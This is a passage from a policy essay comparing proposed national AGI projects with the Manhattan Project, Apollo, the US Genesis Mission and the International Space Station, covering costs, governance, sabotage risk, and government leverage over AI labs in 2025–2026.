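### Whether a merger is inevitable

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises, including rapid progress and great military importance, but not his conclusion that such a project is inevitable. Tabarrok points out that armies also depend on electricity, steel, computers and the internet, which governments buy. Anyone can study electricity, but governments keep the last few steps secret, such as the blueprints of a B-2 bomber. A general AI model might likewise be a raw input that armed forces combine with their own secret data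 and tools. Tabarrok considers nuclear weapons the exception because the government controls so much of their production.

One reader replied that AI, unlike electricity, has model weights that a thief could copy, so the government will want to guard them. But the government could respond with security rules for private labs, a much smaller step than merging them. The reader's argument is also strongest when the leading model is far ahead of what rivals can build. Chinese labs are only months behind, so a thief would gain little time, although theft is worth more in cyber capabilities, where the lag is longer.

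This debate stems from a disagreement about what AGI would be. An article in Lawfare argues that it would be a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon" that brings decisive advantage simply by existing. If that is right, a country would gain more from using AI widely than from having it first, and a secret project would hinder that wider use. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks a lead of months could decide a war. Nobody has the evidence to settle this because AGI doesn't exist yet.

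### Sabotage by rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals who feared losing would sabotage a US AI project aimed at permanent dominance, first through spying and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Schmidt's own think tank, however, had just recommended programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

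Harris and Harris largely agree about the risk of sabotage and draw the opposite conclusion. They expect a public project to lead China to accelerate its own work and disrupt America's. But they think a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke the same response and have much weaker defences. China might wait until the lab had almost succeeded, steal the model and then wreck the data centre. Harris and Harris propose hardening the sites enough to make any attack traceable, so the United States could threaten to retaliate.

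The important question is how much government involvement would add to a rival's fear. An army-backed programme meant to secure a lasting advantage is more alarming than a company selling software to the world. Harris and Harris explicitly give their project that purpose, and they also want it to begin offensive operations against China from the start, which would very likely provoke retaliation. A programme limited to defending the existing labs would give China less reason to attack, and it would meet a good part of Harris and Harris's security concern.

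### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

US officials have adopted the comparison too. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons objects to the comparison in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), though she finds part of it useful. Both nuclear weapons and advanced AI leave grave decisions to individuals. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model. But the nuclear command system has no equivalent of a public release. A missile does its damage directly, within about half an hour, while the harm from a model comes later, through what its many users do with it.

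Aschenbrenner presents the nuclear chain of command as the proven alternative to a chief executive, but for launch decisions that chain ends with one person, which is a problem for his argument. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this arrangement and that members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Moving AI into the government would make the person in charge answerable to voters, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone else to agree to that person's decisions.

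The historian Adam Tooze describes a different mismatch in a Financial Times column of October 2026. He argues that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose. Its leading figures are entrepreneurs with large conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, people suspect them of protecting their market position. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze quotes the column's description of technologies fuelled by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" and repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

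Someone who accepts Tooze's account could still want the state to take over. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalization because a weapon of mass destruction should not be in the hands of oligarchs, a reason unrelated to winning a race with China. But public control would remove the commercial pressure only if private investors no longer depended on the results. Harris and Harris would keep those investors and pay them from sales of the project's models. If a government followed their plan and later wanted to stop the project, it would have to deal with opposition from shareholders as well as generals.

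## The Apollo programme and the case for copying it

Apollo began with a public promise on 25 May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. At the time, the country had fifteen minutes of experience in human spaceflight. Robert Gilruth, who ran the spacecraft side of the programme, recalled in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999) that he had told Kennedy beforehand he wasn't sure NASA, the civilian space agency, could do it.

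Unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo had to progress in public. Anyone could see whether NASA was on schedule, and Congress voted on its funding every year.

### How NASA ran it

Private firms did most of the building and employed most of the about 400,000 people who worked on Apollo at its height. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket. North American also built the main spacecraft, Grumman built the lander, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the guidance computers.

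NASA kept authority over the design. Its *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, from the inquiry into a fatal fire in 1967, sets out the chain of command. A programme director in Washington controlled the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements. Under him, a centre in Houston managed the spacecraft, one in Alabama the rockets and one in Florida the launches. The head of the Houston centre was responsible for the spacecraft's design and performance, even while it was in a contractor's factory or on the launch pad. NASA also posted staff at the contractors' plants to monitor the work.

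Firms could build parts separately because they agreed how the parts would fit together. An interface between two parts might be a ring of bolts, an electrical plug or a limit on weight. Eight panels of engineers from NASA and its contractors, with 24 sub-panels, settled these details and recorded them in Interface Control Documents. Each firm could then work on its own side of an interface without following every change on the other. According to *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, the NASA centres prepared a formal revision when a change affected cost, performance or schedule.

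In *Managing the Moon Program*, NASA's chief historian, Roger Launius, describes this as centralised authority over everything from design to spare parts. *Suddenly, Tomorrow Came*, a history of the Houston centre, calls the contractors "cooperators" who helped design the spacecraft as well as build it. Both descriptions fit, since NASA set the requirements and judged the results, but the firms had a good deal of say in how to meet them.

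### The lunar module, from contract to landing

In 1962 NASA decided that the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down and back. Grumman, an aircraft maker, was ready for this partly by luck. It had bid for the main spacecraft with three other firms, and each had studied a different way of getting to the Moon. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, says that Grumman got this one by chance. They lost to North American, but NASA then wanted a separate contractor for the lander and barred North American from bidding.

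NASA and Grumman signed the contract on 14 January 1963, when the design was still far from final, according to American Spacecraft's *Lunar Module*. At first each manufacturer was to design and test the docking equipment on its own vehicle. Two months later North American took over the docking equipment for both vehicles, along with the cone-shaped adapter that would hold the lander during launch. Grumman sent North American a mock-up to check that the lander would fit and the adapter's panels would open.

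Weight was harder to settle between firms, because the rocket had to lift every kilogram added to the lander. By mid-1964 the lander was nearing its limit of 13,300 kilograms. *Chariots for Apollo* records that Wernher von Braun, who ran the rocket centre, promised to try to get another 2,000 kilograms of lift out of the Saturn V. Grumman, which was building the lander, could not have ordered that itself. When Grumman's test equipment fell behind, NASA's spacecraft manager insisted that it use some from its rival, North American, which Grumman could not have obtained so easily on its own.

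The first lunar lander was due in Florida in November 1966 but arrived in June 1967. On 22 January 1968, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, it flew in Earth orbit without a crew and fired its engines to rehearse the steps of a landing. The engine that would lift the astronauts off the Moon still burned unstably, so NASA hired a second firm, Rocketdyne, to develop another fuel injector while Bell, the original maker, kept working on its version. NASA eventually used Rocketdyne's injector. The first lander meant for a crew reached Florida in June 1968 with more than 100 deficiencies. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in a later lander in July 1969.

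The interface system had gaps. In *Apollo Guidance Computer Activities*, a guidance engineer recalls settling his side of an interface with North American, then finding that Grumman wanted something different. He also thought the two spacecraft should have used the same air scrubbers. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13's main spacecraft in April 1970, the crew took refuge in the lander, but the main spacecraft's square scrubber canisters didn't fit the lander's round sockets. The astronauts had to make an adapter from plastic, cardboard and tape.

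### What Apollo cost

Chessen and Martell put the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4% of GDP a year each. Berg and Ho used 0.8% for Apollo, but that figure is for the programme's peak, so the two are not directly comparable.

Stine's study for the Congressional Research Service counts $3.0 billion for Apollo in the 1966 fiscal year. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, reconstructed the costs from NASA's budget documents and gets $3.33 billion, because he includes buildings, overheads and the tracking network. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* put all of NASA's spending that year at $5.93 billion. A companion table from the U.S. Government Printing Office gives GDP as $752.9 billion. Dividing one by the other resolves the disagreement:

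| What the figure covers | Spending, fiscal 1966 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (Congressional Research Service) | $3.0 billion | 0.40% |
| Apollo with facilities and overheads (Dreier) | $3.33 billion | 0.44% |
| All of NASA | $5.93 billion | 0.79% |

So 0.8% is NASA's share of GDP, and Apollo's share was about half that. By Dreier's figures, Apollo took 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP from 1964 to 1967 and averaged about 0.2% over its fourteen years, so Chessen and Martell are right about the peak but not about every year. Apollo's peak share of GDP would be $120 billion to $135 billion today, about half of Berg and Ho's Apollo-size budget and close to their Manhattan-size one.

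Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Spending peaked about three years before the first landing, when the hardest design problems were still unsolved.

### Kennedy's offer of a joint mission

Apollo's rising cost was probably one reason Kennedy looked for a partner. On 20 September 1963, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, an idea he had raised privately with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1961. The Soviet government gave no official answer to the speech.

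Congress was hostile to the idea. In October the House of Representatives voted to stop NASA from spending its budget on a joint landing with any other country unless Congress agreed, and the final budget law kept that condition. On 12 November Kennedy told NASA's head, James Webb, to draw up proposals for cooperation anyway. Kennedy was assassinated ten days later. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, left the offer open, but nothing came of it. The United States and the Soviet Union first flew a joint mission in 1975, when an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz in Earth orbit.

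Khrushchev's son later said his father had started to accept the idea. Since the governments never negotiated, nobody knows whether they could have agreed on who would build what. The reaction in Congress is better evidence. Many members had voted for Apollo as a way to beat the Soviet Union, so they had little reason to pay for sharing it.

### The fire of 1967

On 27 January 1967 a fire swept through an Apollo capsule on the launch pad and killed the three astronauts sealed inside, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. They were doing a "plugs out" test, a rehearsal in which the spacecraft ran on its own power.

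A NASA board, led by the director of one of the agency's own research centres, investigated the fire. It could not identify the exact spark but thought an electrical fault was the most likely cause. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and contained many ordinary materials, which burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the pressure of the fire. Because the rocket carried no fuel, nobody had classed the test as hazardous, and rescue teams were not ready. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, lists the escape system, poor wiring and pure oxygen among several management failures that the review identified.

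Schedule pressure had made these problems easier to overlook. According to the essay, the mission controller Gene Kranz told his team afterwards, "We were too gung-ho about the schedule." He said they had seen problems every day and nobody had stood up to stop the work. In December 1965, NASA's programme director had also sent North American a harsh review of its performance, but Congress learned of it only after the fire.

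NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months but continued uncrewed tests of the rocket and the lander. North American built a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced flammable materials and protected the wiring. The cabin now held a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad.

Central control did not prevent the Apollo 1 fire, and NASA itself had accepted the use of pure oxygen. But central control did help with the response, because one agency could halt every crewed flight and impose changes on all its contractors. Public attention also helped, because Congress held hearings and NASA had to explain itself. The scientists who worried about the atomic bomb in 1945 had no similar public forum for their concerns.

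The pause also lost the United States less ground to the Soviet Union than it might have, because Soviet crewed flights stopped too. A cosmonaut died in April 1967 when his Soyuz spacecraft crashed, and no Soviet crew flew again until October 1968, the month Apollo resumed crewed flights. An AI lab that stopped work after an accident could not count on its rivals stopping too.

Even NASA soon faced schedule pressure again. In the summer of 1968 the lander was late, and American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon. NASA changed its plans and sent Apollo 8 into lunar orbit that December without a lander. It was only the second crewed Apollo flight and the first to carry people on a Saturn V. The mission succeeded, but the crew had no lander to use as a backup engine and refuge, as the Apollo 13 crew later did to survive.

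### Chessen and Martell's Apollo for AGI

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, made their case in Lawfare in April 2025, in reply to the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project. They argue first that people adopt technologies they trust, and that a secret military AGI project would add to public suspicion. Their example is nuclear power, which they say has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public support because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also turned people against it, so its military origins are only part of the explanation.

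Their economic case for widespread use of AI draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. To speed up diffusion, their programme would pay for AI education and shared tools for particular industries. It would also set up advice centres for small businesses, like the offices that have long helped American farmers adopt new methods. Its targets would include personalised teaching, health care, public services and cyber defence.

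They would also fund research that companies neglect. Most private money goes into the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. If a different approach works better, China might find it first. Other funds would go to safety research, protecting the models from theft, a national store of training data, and new power stations.

Chessen and Martell argue that a Manhattan-style project could start a militarised race with China that the United States might lose. Larger models need data centres and electricity, and China is very good at building both. They think presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific undertaking would lower the risk of conflict.

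### How well the comparison holds

Apollo was itself a race. In April 1961 Kennedy asked for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win", as The Planetary Society recounts. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, writes that the United States funded it "like a race it had to win". Apollo had civilian management and public launches, but the Soviet government still responded by secretly approving a plan in August 1964 to land a cosmonaut on the Moon.

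The argument about provocation still has some merit. The essay in Communications of the ACM compares the space race to jousting, a contest that took the place of real fighting. The space race could do this because reaching the Moon first gave neither side a way to defeat the other. AGI might well give one side that power, and Chessen and Martell themselves call it critical to national defence and want American dominance in AI. Chinese planners would probably care more about what the models could do than about which agency ran the programme.

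Apollo also had only one customer and didn't need to find a market, whereas Chessen and Martell's plan depends on millions of people and firms choosing to use AI. A closer parallel in Stine's study for the Congressional Research Service is the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis. That research had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell on the open market. It cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo, and Stine reports that people generally consider it less successful. Chessen and Martell's programme has seven aims and could run into the same problems.

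Apollo's record of spreading technology is mixed. Each guidance computer used about 5,000 simple chips, and by the essay's account NASA's demand helped cut their price from around $1,000 to about $20 each. But the author thinks a quarter of Apollo's money would have done more for technology if the National Science Foundation had spent it. ARPANET, the government network that grew into the internet, had received less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding by the time Apollo ended, and it spread because people found it useful. Chessen and Martell credit Apollo with helping to start the commercial launch industry, but the essay attributes that industry's progress to a different method, in which companies start small and cut costs step by step.

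Apollo is also not a good model for research outside the dominant method. NASA had a deadline, so it preferred proven technology even when it cost more. Nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough, so a programme to develop new kinds of AI would need to tolerate long delays and many failures.

The biggest gap in the proposal is that Chessen and Martell do not say who would train the models or hold the weights. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye notes that the government planned and coordinated Apollo in detail, while nobody does this for AGI. He prefers to copy Operation Warp Speed, the partnership that sped Covid vaccines into production. The government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and provide security, while private labs would continue to do most of the work. This is easier to imagine than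 a new NASA for AI, but it would give officials much less power to stop a lab that was moving too fast.

Openness is also riskier with AI. Drawings of the lunar module were of little use without factories and a giant rocket, but people can use a downloaded model to teach children or to attack computer networks. Chessen and Martell expect attempts to lock up AGI knowledge to fail and to slow American progress, but they also want to protect expensive models from theft. A programme could address both concerns by publishing its budgets, safety research and accident reports while withholding its most dangerous models. NASA set a useful precedent with its report on the fire, in which it told the public a great deal about what had gone wrong while giving the Soviet Union little help in reaching the Moon.

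## The Genesis Mission and the US government's hold on AI companies

The US government now has a large AI programme of its own. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that officials also compared it to Apollo.

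The Genesis Mission's structure has little in common with the Manhattan Project's. Genesis distributes money and computing power among hundreds of research teams, while the frontier labs continue to build their own models. The US government gained much more power over those labs in 2026, but through export controls, contracts and threats unrelated to Genesis.

### A shared platform for scientists

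The energy secretary carries out the Genesis Mission through the Department of Energy, which traces its origins partly to the Manhattan Project. The president's science adviser sets the mission's overall direction and coordinates the other agencies. Neither official has the authority Groves had. The other agencies take part under their own laws, and the order provided no money, so federal spending on the mission depends on Congress.

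The Genesis Mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared computing system meant to give approved researchers access to the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and the government's scientific datasets. It should also offer AI models trained for particular sciences, and agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Some projects will add robotic laboratories. In materials research, for example, a model predicts a useful material, machines make and measure it, and the results improve the next prediction.

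The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try the platform on at least one. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, published by the White House in July 2026, describes 18 challenges, including childhood cancer, cheaper electricity and the analysis of decades of space data. One challenge is to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons, which is the closest Genesis comes to the work of the Manhattan Project.

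The Genesis Mission's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. There is no agreed way to measure that, so Genesis can't have a decisive test like the Manhattan Project's in the New Mexico desert.

### AI companies as suppliers

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), they had either expressed interest or already had related projects with the department. Competing chipmakers also signed, including AMD, Cerebras, Intel and Nvidia. Such memorandums usually state intent and impose few binding duties, so the labs probably gave up little by signing.

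By July 2026 there was also a Genesis Mission Consortium, made up of all 17 Department of Energy national laboratories, five nuclear-security sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had promised support worth more than $800 million in computing time, access to models, cloud services, expertise and cash. It has the structure of a consortium, since the members remain separate organizations and each contributes something. But they are jointly providing a research service, so a lab can let scientists use its model while still keeping the weights and deciding what to train next.

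The Department of Energy wants new models designed for science, and in August 2026 it invited companies, universities and research institutes to help produce a set with open weights (Department of Energy, 2026). Arcee AI is leading development of the first model, and government scientists are supplying scientific material for it, according to the company's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. Anyone will be able to download the weights, whereas Groves kept work on the bomb secret.

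### The July awards

On 22 July 2026 the department selected its first 278 projects. Universities lead 60% of them. Companies are the most numerous participants but lead few projects, as the figures in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) show:

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
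| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

Wright said there had been more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. The department's announcement gave no count but said the response was the largest in its history. If Wright's figure is correct, fewer than 6% succeeded. Those teams had won only the right to negotiate, and the department can still cancel a selection before it pays.

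The $5 billion in the headlines covers commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, and the White House didn't break it down by agency or year. The 278 projects seem to account for a small part of it. MeriTalk's *DOE announces first 278 Genesis Mission projects* puts the research funding available at $293 million, an average of about $1 million per project, though the largest, on nuclear energy, is due to receive $60 million over three years.

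In October the Department of Energy added 12 "Phase II" projects and six "Phase I" ones. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the new Phase II awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the two rounds.

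Even the full $5 billion is small beside private spending. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 comes to about that much every eight days.

The White House has since adopted grander terms, describing Genesis on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* as the flagship of "SI-for-Science", where SI stands for super intelligence. The website also promotes "SI literacy" for schoolchildren, so the government seems to mean AI in general, not superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

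### Japan and the Kyoto Vision

Trump's order dealt with foreign partners in one sentence, which asked officials to look for opportunities to collaborate. Japan became the first partner in June 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) sets out a plan for each country to invest $500 million over five years, if the money is approved. Eleven joint teams from 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese institutions will work on subjects such as fusion, quantum science and robotic laboratories, with access to supercomputers in both countries. The programme has a budget and a division of work, but neither country is offering the other part of a frontier model.

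The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science involves more countries and much less commitment. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed it at a science forum in Kyoto in October 2026. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea among them. Canada, China, France and India are not on the list. The governments promise to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing. They also support new ways of funding science, such as prizes and rapid grants, and more help for young scientists.

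The one-page text does not oblige its signatories to build anything together. Curry (2026), in *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold*, calls it sensible but "rather innocuous" and finds no specific commitments in it. He is more worried about the Trump administration policy paper behind it, which he thinks is openly nationalistic and overlooks what science gains from international collaboration. The body that represents Germany's university heads also objected after the German government signed, insisting that scientific principles should guide research funding. A government can endorse a text like this without giving anything up, so the signatures are poor evidence that these countries would accept the terms of a shared AI project.

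### Power over the labs without a merger

In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), treats the result as licensing in practice.

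Export controls restrict what companies may provide to foreigners, and officials can tighten them without a new vote in Congress. This gives officials strong leverage over a lab that sells access to its models worldwide. A company that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to volunteer for early testing. Outsiders can't easily judge how officials use this power. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that the government was withholding details of the framework.

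Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits. It also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of defence contracts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security.

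The Pentagon went ahead with the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same reasoning applies to any outside supplier that keeps control of its model, so it could eventually lead the government to want model weights of its own.

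The threat to use the Defense Production Act is harder to assess. The US government has often used the law to get existing goods sooner. Making a company retrain a model to remove its limits would be closer to directing the company's research, and it is very unclear whether the courts would allow that.

US officials have also discussed taking equity stakes in AI companies. In August 2025, the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for subsidies, but without a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI lab would give taxpayers a share of the profits but give officials little control, less than they already have through export controls. It would also give the government a financial interest in the lab's growth, which would be a conflict of interest if the government also decides whether the lab's next model is safe to release.

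### The argument over nationalisation

None of these measures would satisfy Ackerman, the journalist who wants to nationalise the labs, because the same founders and investors would still own the models. The events of June give his argument some support. The government already treats the most capable models as too dangerous for an ordinary market, and its controls are improvised and largely hidden from the public. Congress could require hearings and independent inspectors for a publicly owned lab, but it could also require them through a licensing law and leave the labs private.

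The Pentagon dispute is a serious problem for Ackerman's position. Anthropic could refuse the military's terms and go to court because it was a separate company. The managers of a state-owned lab would find both much harder. Nationalisation would transfer the models from a few very rich people to whoever controls the executive branch, which in this case wanted to use them without restrictions.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes nationalisation and is wary of any central control of AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that a global regulatory authority would be unwise and unlikely to work. He also thinks pausing AI development is futile, because many countries would never give up abilities that their adversaries were developing. He prefers constant coordination among governments, developers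 and professional bodies, and wants the United States to match its adversaries' abilities.

By the same logic, replacing several competing labs with one public owner would be risky while Chinese labs are only months behind. A reorganisation could easily use up that lead, and researchers might leave. The argument is weaker against the milder measures, since the American labs kept releasing better models throughout 2026. Thierer's approach also needs companies to cooperate, because coordination alone would not stop a lab that insisted on releasing a model the government thought dangerous.

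### How close this comes to a single project

The 2026 measures mainly affect secrecy and the treatment of rivals, two of the five choices that distinguish a single project from a consortium. Officials can now examine some models before the public knows much about them, and they won't publish the rules for doing so. But the labs still keep their methods from one another, so the country now has some of a secret project's lack of accountability without the benefit of pooled research.

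The government has also shown that it can keep a model off the market. This is far from an exclusive mandate, because no lab has the sole right to train frontier models and Anthropic did not have to stop training its own. But officials could use similar powers to enforce a mandate within the US, or to favour one lab by delaying its competitors.

The other three choices have changed little. No government sponsors the leading models, several companies still build them, and each holds its own weights. Genesis has many sponsors, builders and parts, but it is a separate programme that mostly uses AI made by others.

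The government has less need to merge the labs when it has this much influence over releases. But it has much less say over what they train or how they use a model internally before offering it to others. During that period, someone could steal the weights, and the lab could use the model to speed up its own research. Thirty days' access before release may come too late to deal with either.

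## The International Space Station: partners who each build a part

For most of the International Space Station's life, neither the United States nor Russia could easily have kept it running alone, whereas the other members of the Genesis Mission would carry on if an AI company left. Each station partner owns the parts it supplied, and the partners have kept working together through late deliveries, large cost overruns and a war in Europe.

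President Ronald Reagan ordered NASA to build a permanently crewed station in January 1984 and invited friendly countries to take part. European states, Japan and Canada signed an agreement with the United States in 1988. In December 1993 these partners invited Russia, whose Mir station had given it long experience of keeping people in orbit, and Russia accepted eleven days later. A new agreement followed on 29 January 1998. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) contains its full text.

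Fifteen governments signed the agreement. Eleven of them are European and count as a single partner, acting through the European Space Agency (ESA). Ratification was slow. According to the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, the agreement took effect between the United States and Russia in March 2001, almost five months after the first crew moved in. It took effect for the European states in June 2005, and the register has no ratification date for Britain. Under interim arrangements, the partners were launching hardware well before the agreement bound them.

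### Who supplies and owns what

An annex to the agreement, also published by the Government of Canada, lists what each partner promised to put into orbit:

| Partner and agency | Laboratories | Other parts of the station | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NASA) | Laboratory modules | Living quarters and shared infrastructure | Supply ships |
| Russia (Roscosmos) | Research modules | Service module and shared infrastructure | Ships to supply the station and raise its orbit |
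| Europe (ESA) | Columbus laboratory | None | Ships to supply the station and raise its orbit |
| Japan (JAXA) | Kibo laboratory, with an outdoor platform | None | Supply ships |
| Canada (CSA) | None | Robotic arm system and a more dexterous robot | None |

Raising the orbit matters because the thin air at that height slows the station, which would eventually fall without regular pushes from an engine.

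Zhukov (1999), in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*, describes the negotiators' dilemma over whether the law should treat the station as a single object. They decided it should not. Each partner owns and registers its own modules and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own astronauts. An American astronaut who enters Kibo, Japan's module, therefore remains under American jurisdiction, although the module is under Japanese jurisdiction. Patent law depends on the module where an invention is made, so anything invented in Kibo counts as invented in Japan.

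The United States leads the programme through NASA, which coordinates the work, makes sure the parts work together and sets the overall safety requirements. The other agencies design their own modules and write the detailed safety rules for them. Joint bodies aim to make decisions by consensus. NASA has a separate memorandum with each of the other four agencies, so it is the only agency that is party to all of them.

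The partners share hardware more freely than knowledge. They normally exchange the data needed to connect modules and keep them safe, much as Apollo's contractors did with their interface documents. But they can restrict how others use detailed design and manufacturing data, and no country has to hand over anything its laws forbid it to share. Japan could attach a laboratory to an American module without learning how to build one.

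Any country can leave with a year's notice. Because the station depends on Canada's robotic arm, Canada would have to make sure the United States could keep using the arm if it left, including by supplying drawings and spare parts. The United States would have to compensate Canada for what it took over. The agreement has no similar clause for Russia's engines, which are harder to replace.

### Shares of use, and barter

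Partners earn the right to use the station by supplying parts of it. A partner with a laboratory keeps part of its capacity and gives the rest to those who supply power, cooling and other services. Under the memoranda, ESA keeps 51% of its Columbus laboratory, NASA gets 46.7% and Canada gets 2.3%. Japan keeps 51% of its Kibo laboratory, and NASA and Canada get the same shares as in Columbus. Russia keeps the full use of its own modules. Partners can trade or sell their shares.

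Each partner pays for its own work, and the agreement encourages them to exchange as little money as possible. Partners can also cover their share of the running costs with goods and services. NASA and CSA (1998) agreed that Canada would supply the dexterous robot towards its share. ESA long covered its share by delivering cargo, and in early 2026 it arranged to do so with a new cargo return service, as European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments* reports.

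ESA has published an account of its barter deals. The most instructive is the one that got Columbus into orbit. ESA had a laboratory but no means of launching it, while NASA had the Space Shuttle and wanted more modules. They agreed terms in 1997 and changed them twice:

| Date | ESA's side | NASA's side |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | Two connecting modules, Nodes 2 and 3; freezers and refrigerators; spare parts, engineering and software support | Launch of Columbus and its first experiments on the Shuttle |
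| August 2000 | Redesign of the nodes to do jobs planned for the American living quarters | Purchase of American equipment for Node 3, which ESA had been due to buy |
| July 2002 | More changes to the nodes, and some to the Cupola, an observation module | No more need for nine refrigerators and a spare; a credit towards astronaut training; storage lockers and drawers; cancellation of a debt |

The debt came from another barter. ESA had promised two Cupolas in return for Shuttle flights, but NASA then wanted only one and still provided services worth two. ESA owed the difference until NASA wrote it off in 2002.

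NASA and ESA never had to agree on a market price for a node or a launch. When the exchange became uneven, they added something to one side or dropped something from the other. ESA accepted an imbalance in 2000 because it expected the American equipment to cost much more than NASA had estimated. NASA could keep changing what it wanted, probably in part because ESA had no other way to launch its Columbus laboratory. The Shuttle carried it up in February 2008, more than ten years after the original deal.

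ESA likes barter because the money stays with European industry, but acknowledges that it exposes each side to the other's delays. Cancellations are a risk too. ESA had contributed hardware and expertise to the X-38, an American prototype for a crew lifeboat, before NASA ended the project in 2002.

Barter also put the partners' components in each other's hardware. In 1996 ESA agreed to supply the computer system for Russia's main module in exchange for two docking systems for Europe's cargo ships. Developing its own docking system would have cost ESA considerably more than the computers did. Each side traded equipment it already knew how to make for equipment it would have struggled to produce.

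### Overruns and the late Russian module

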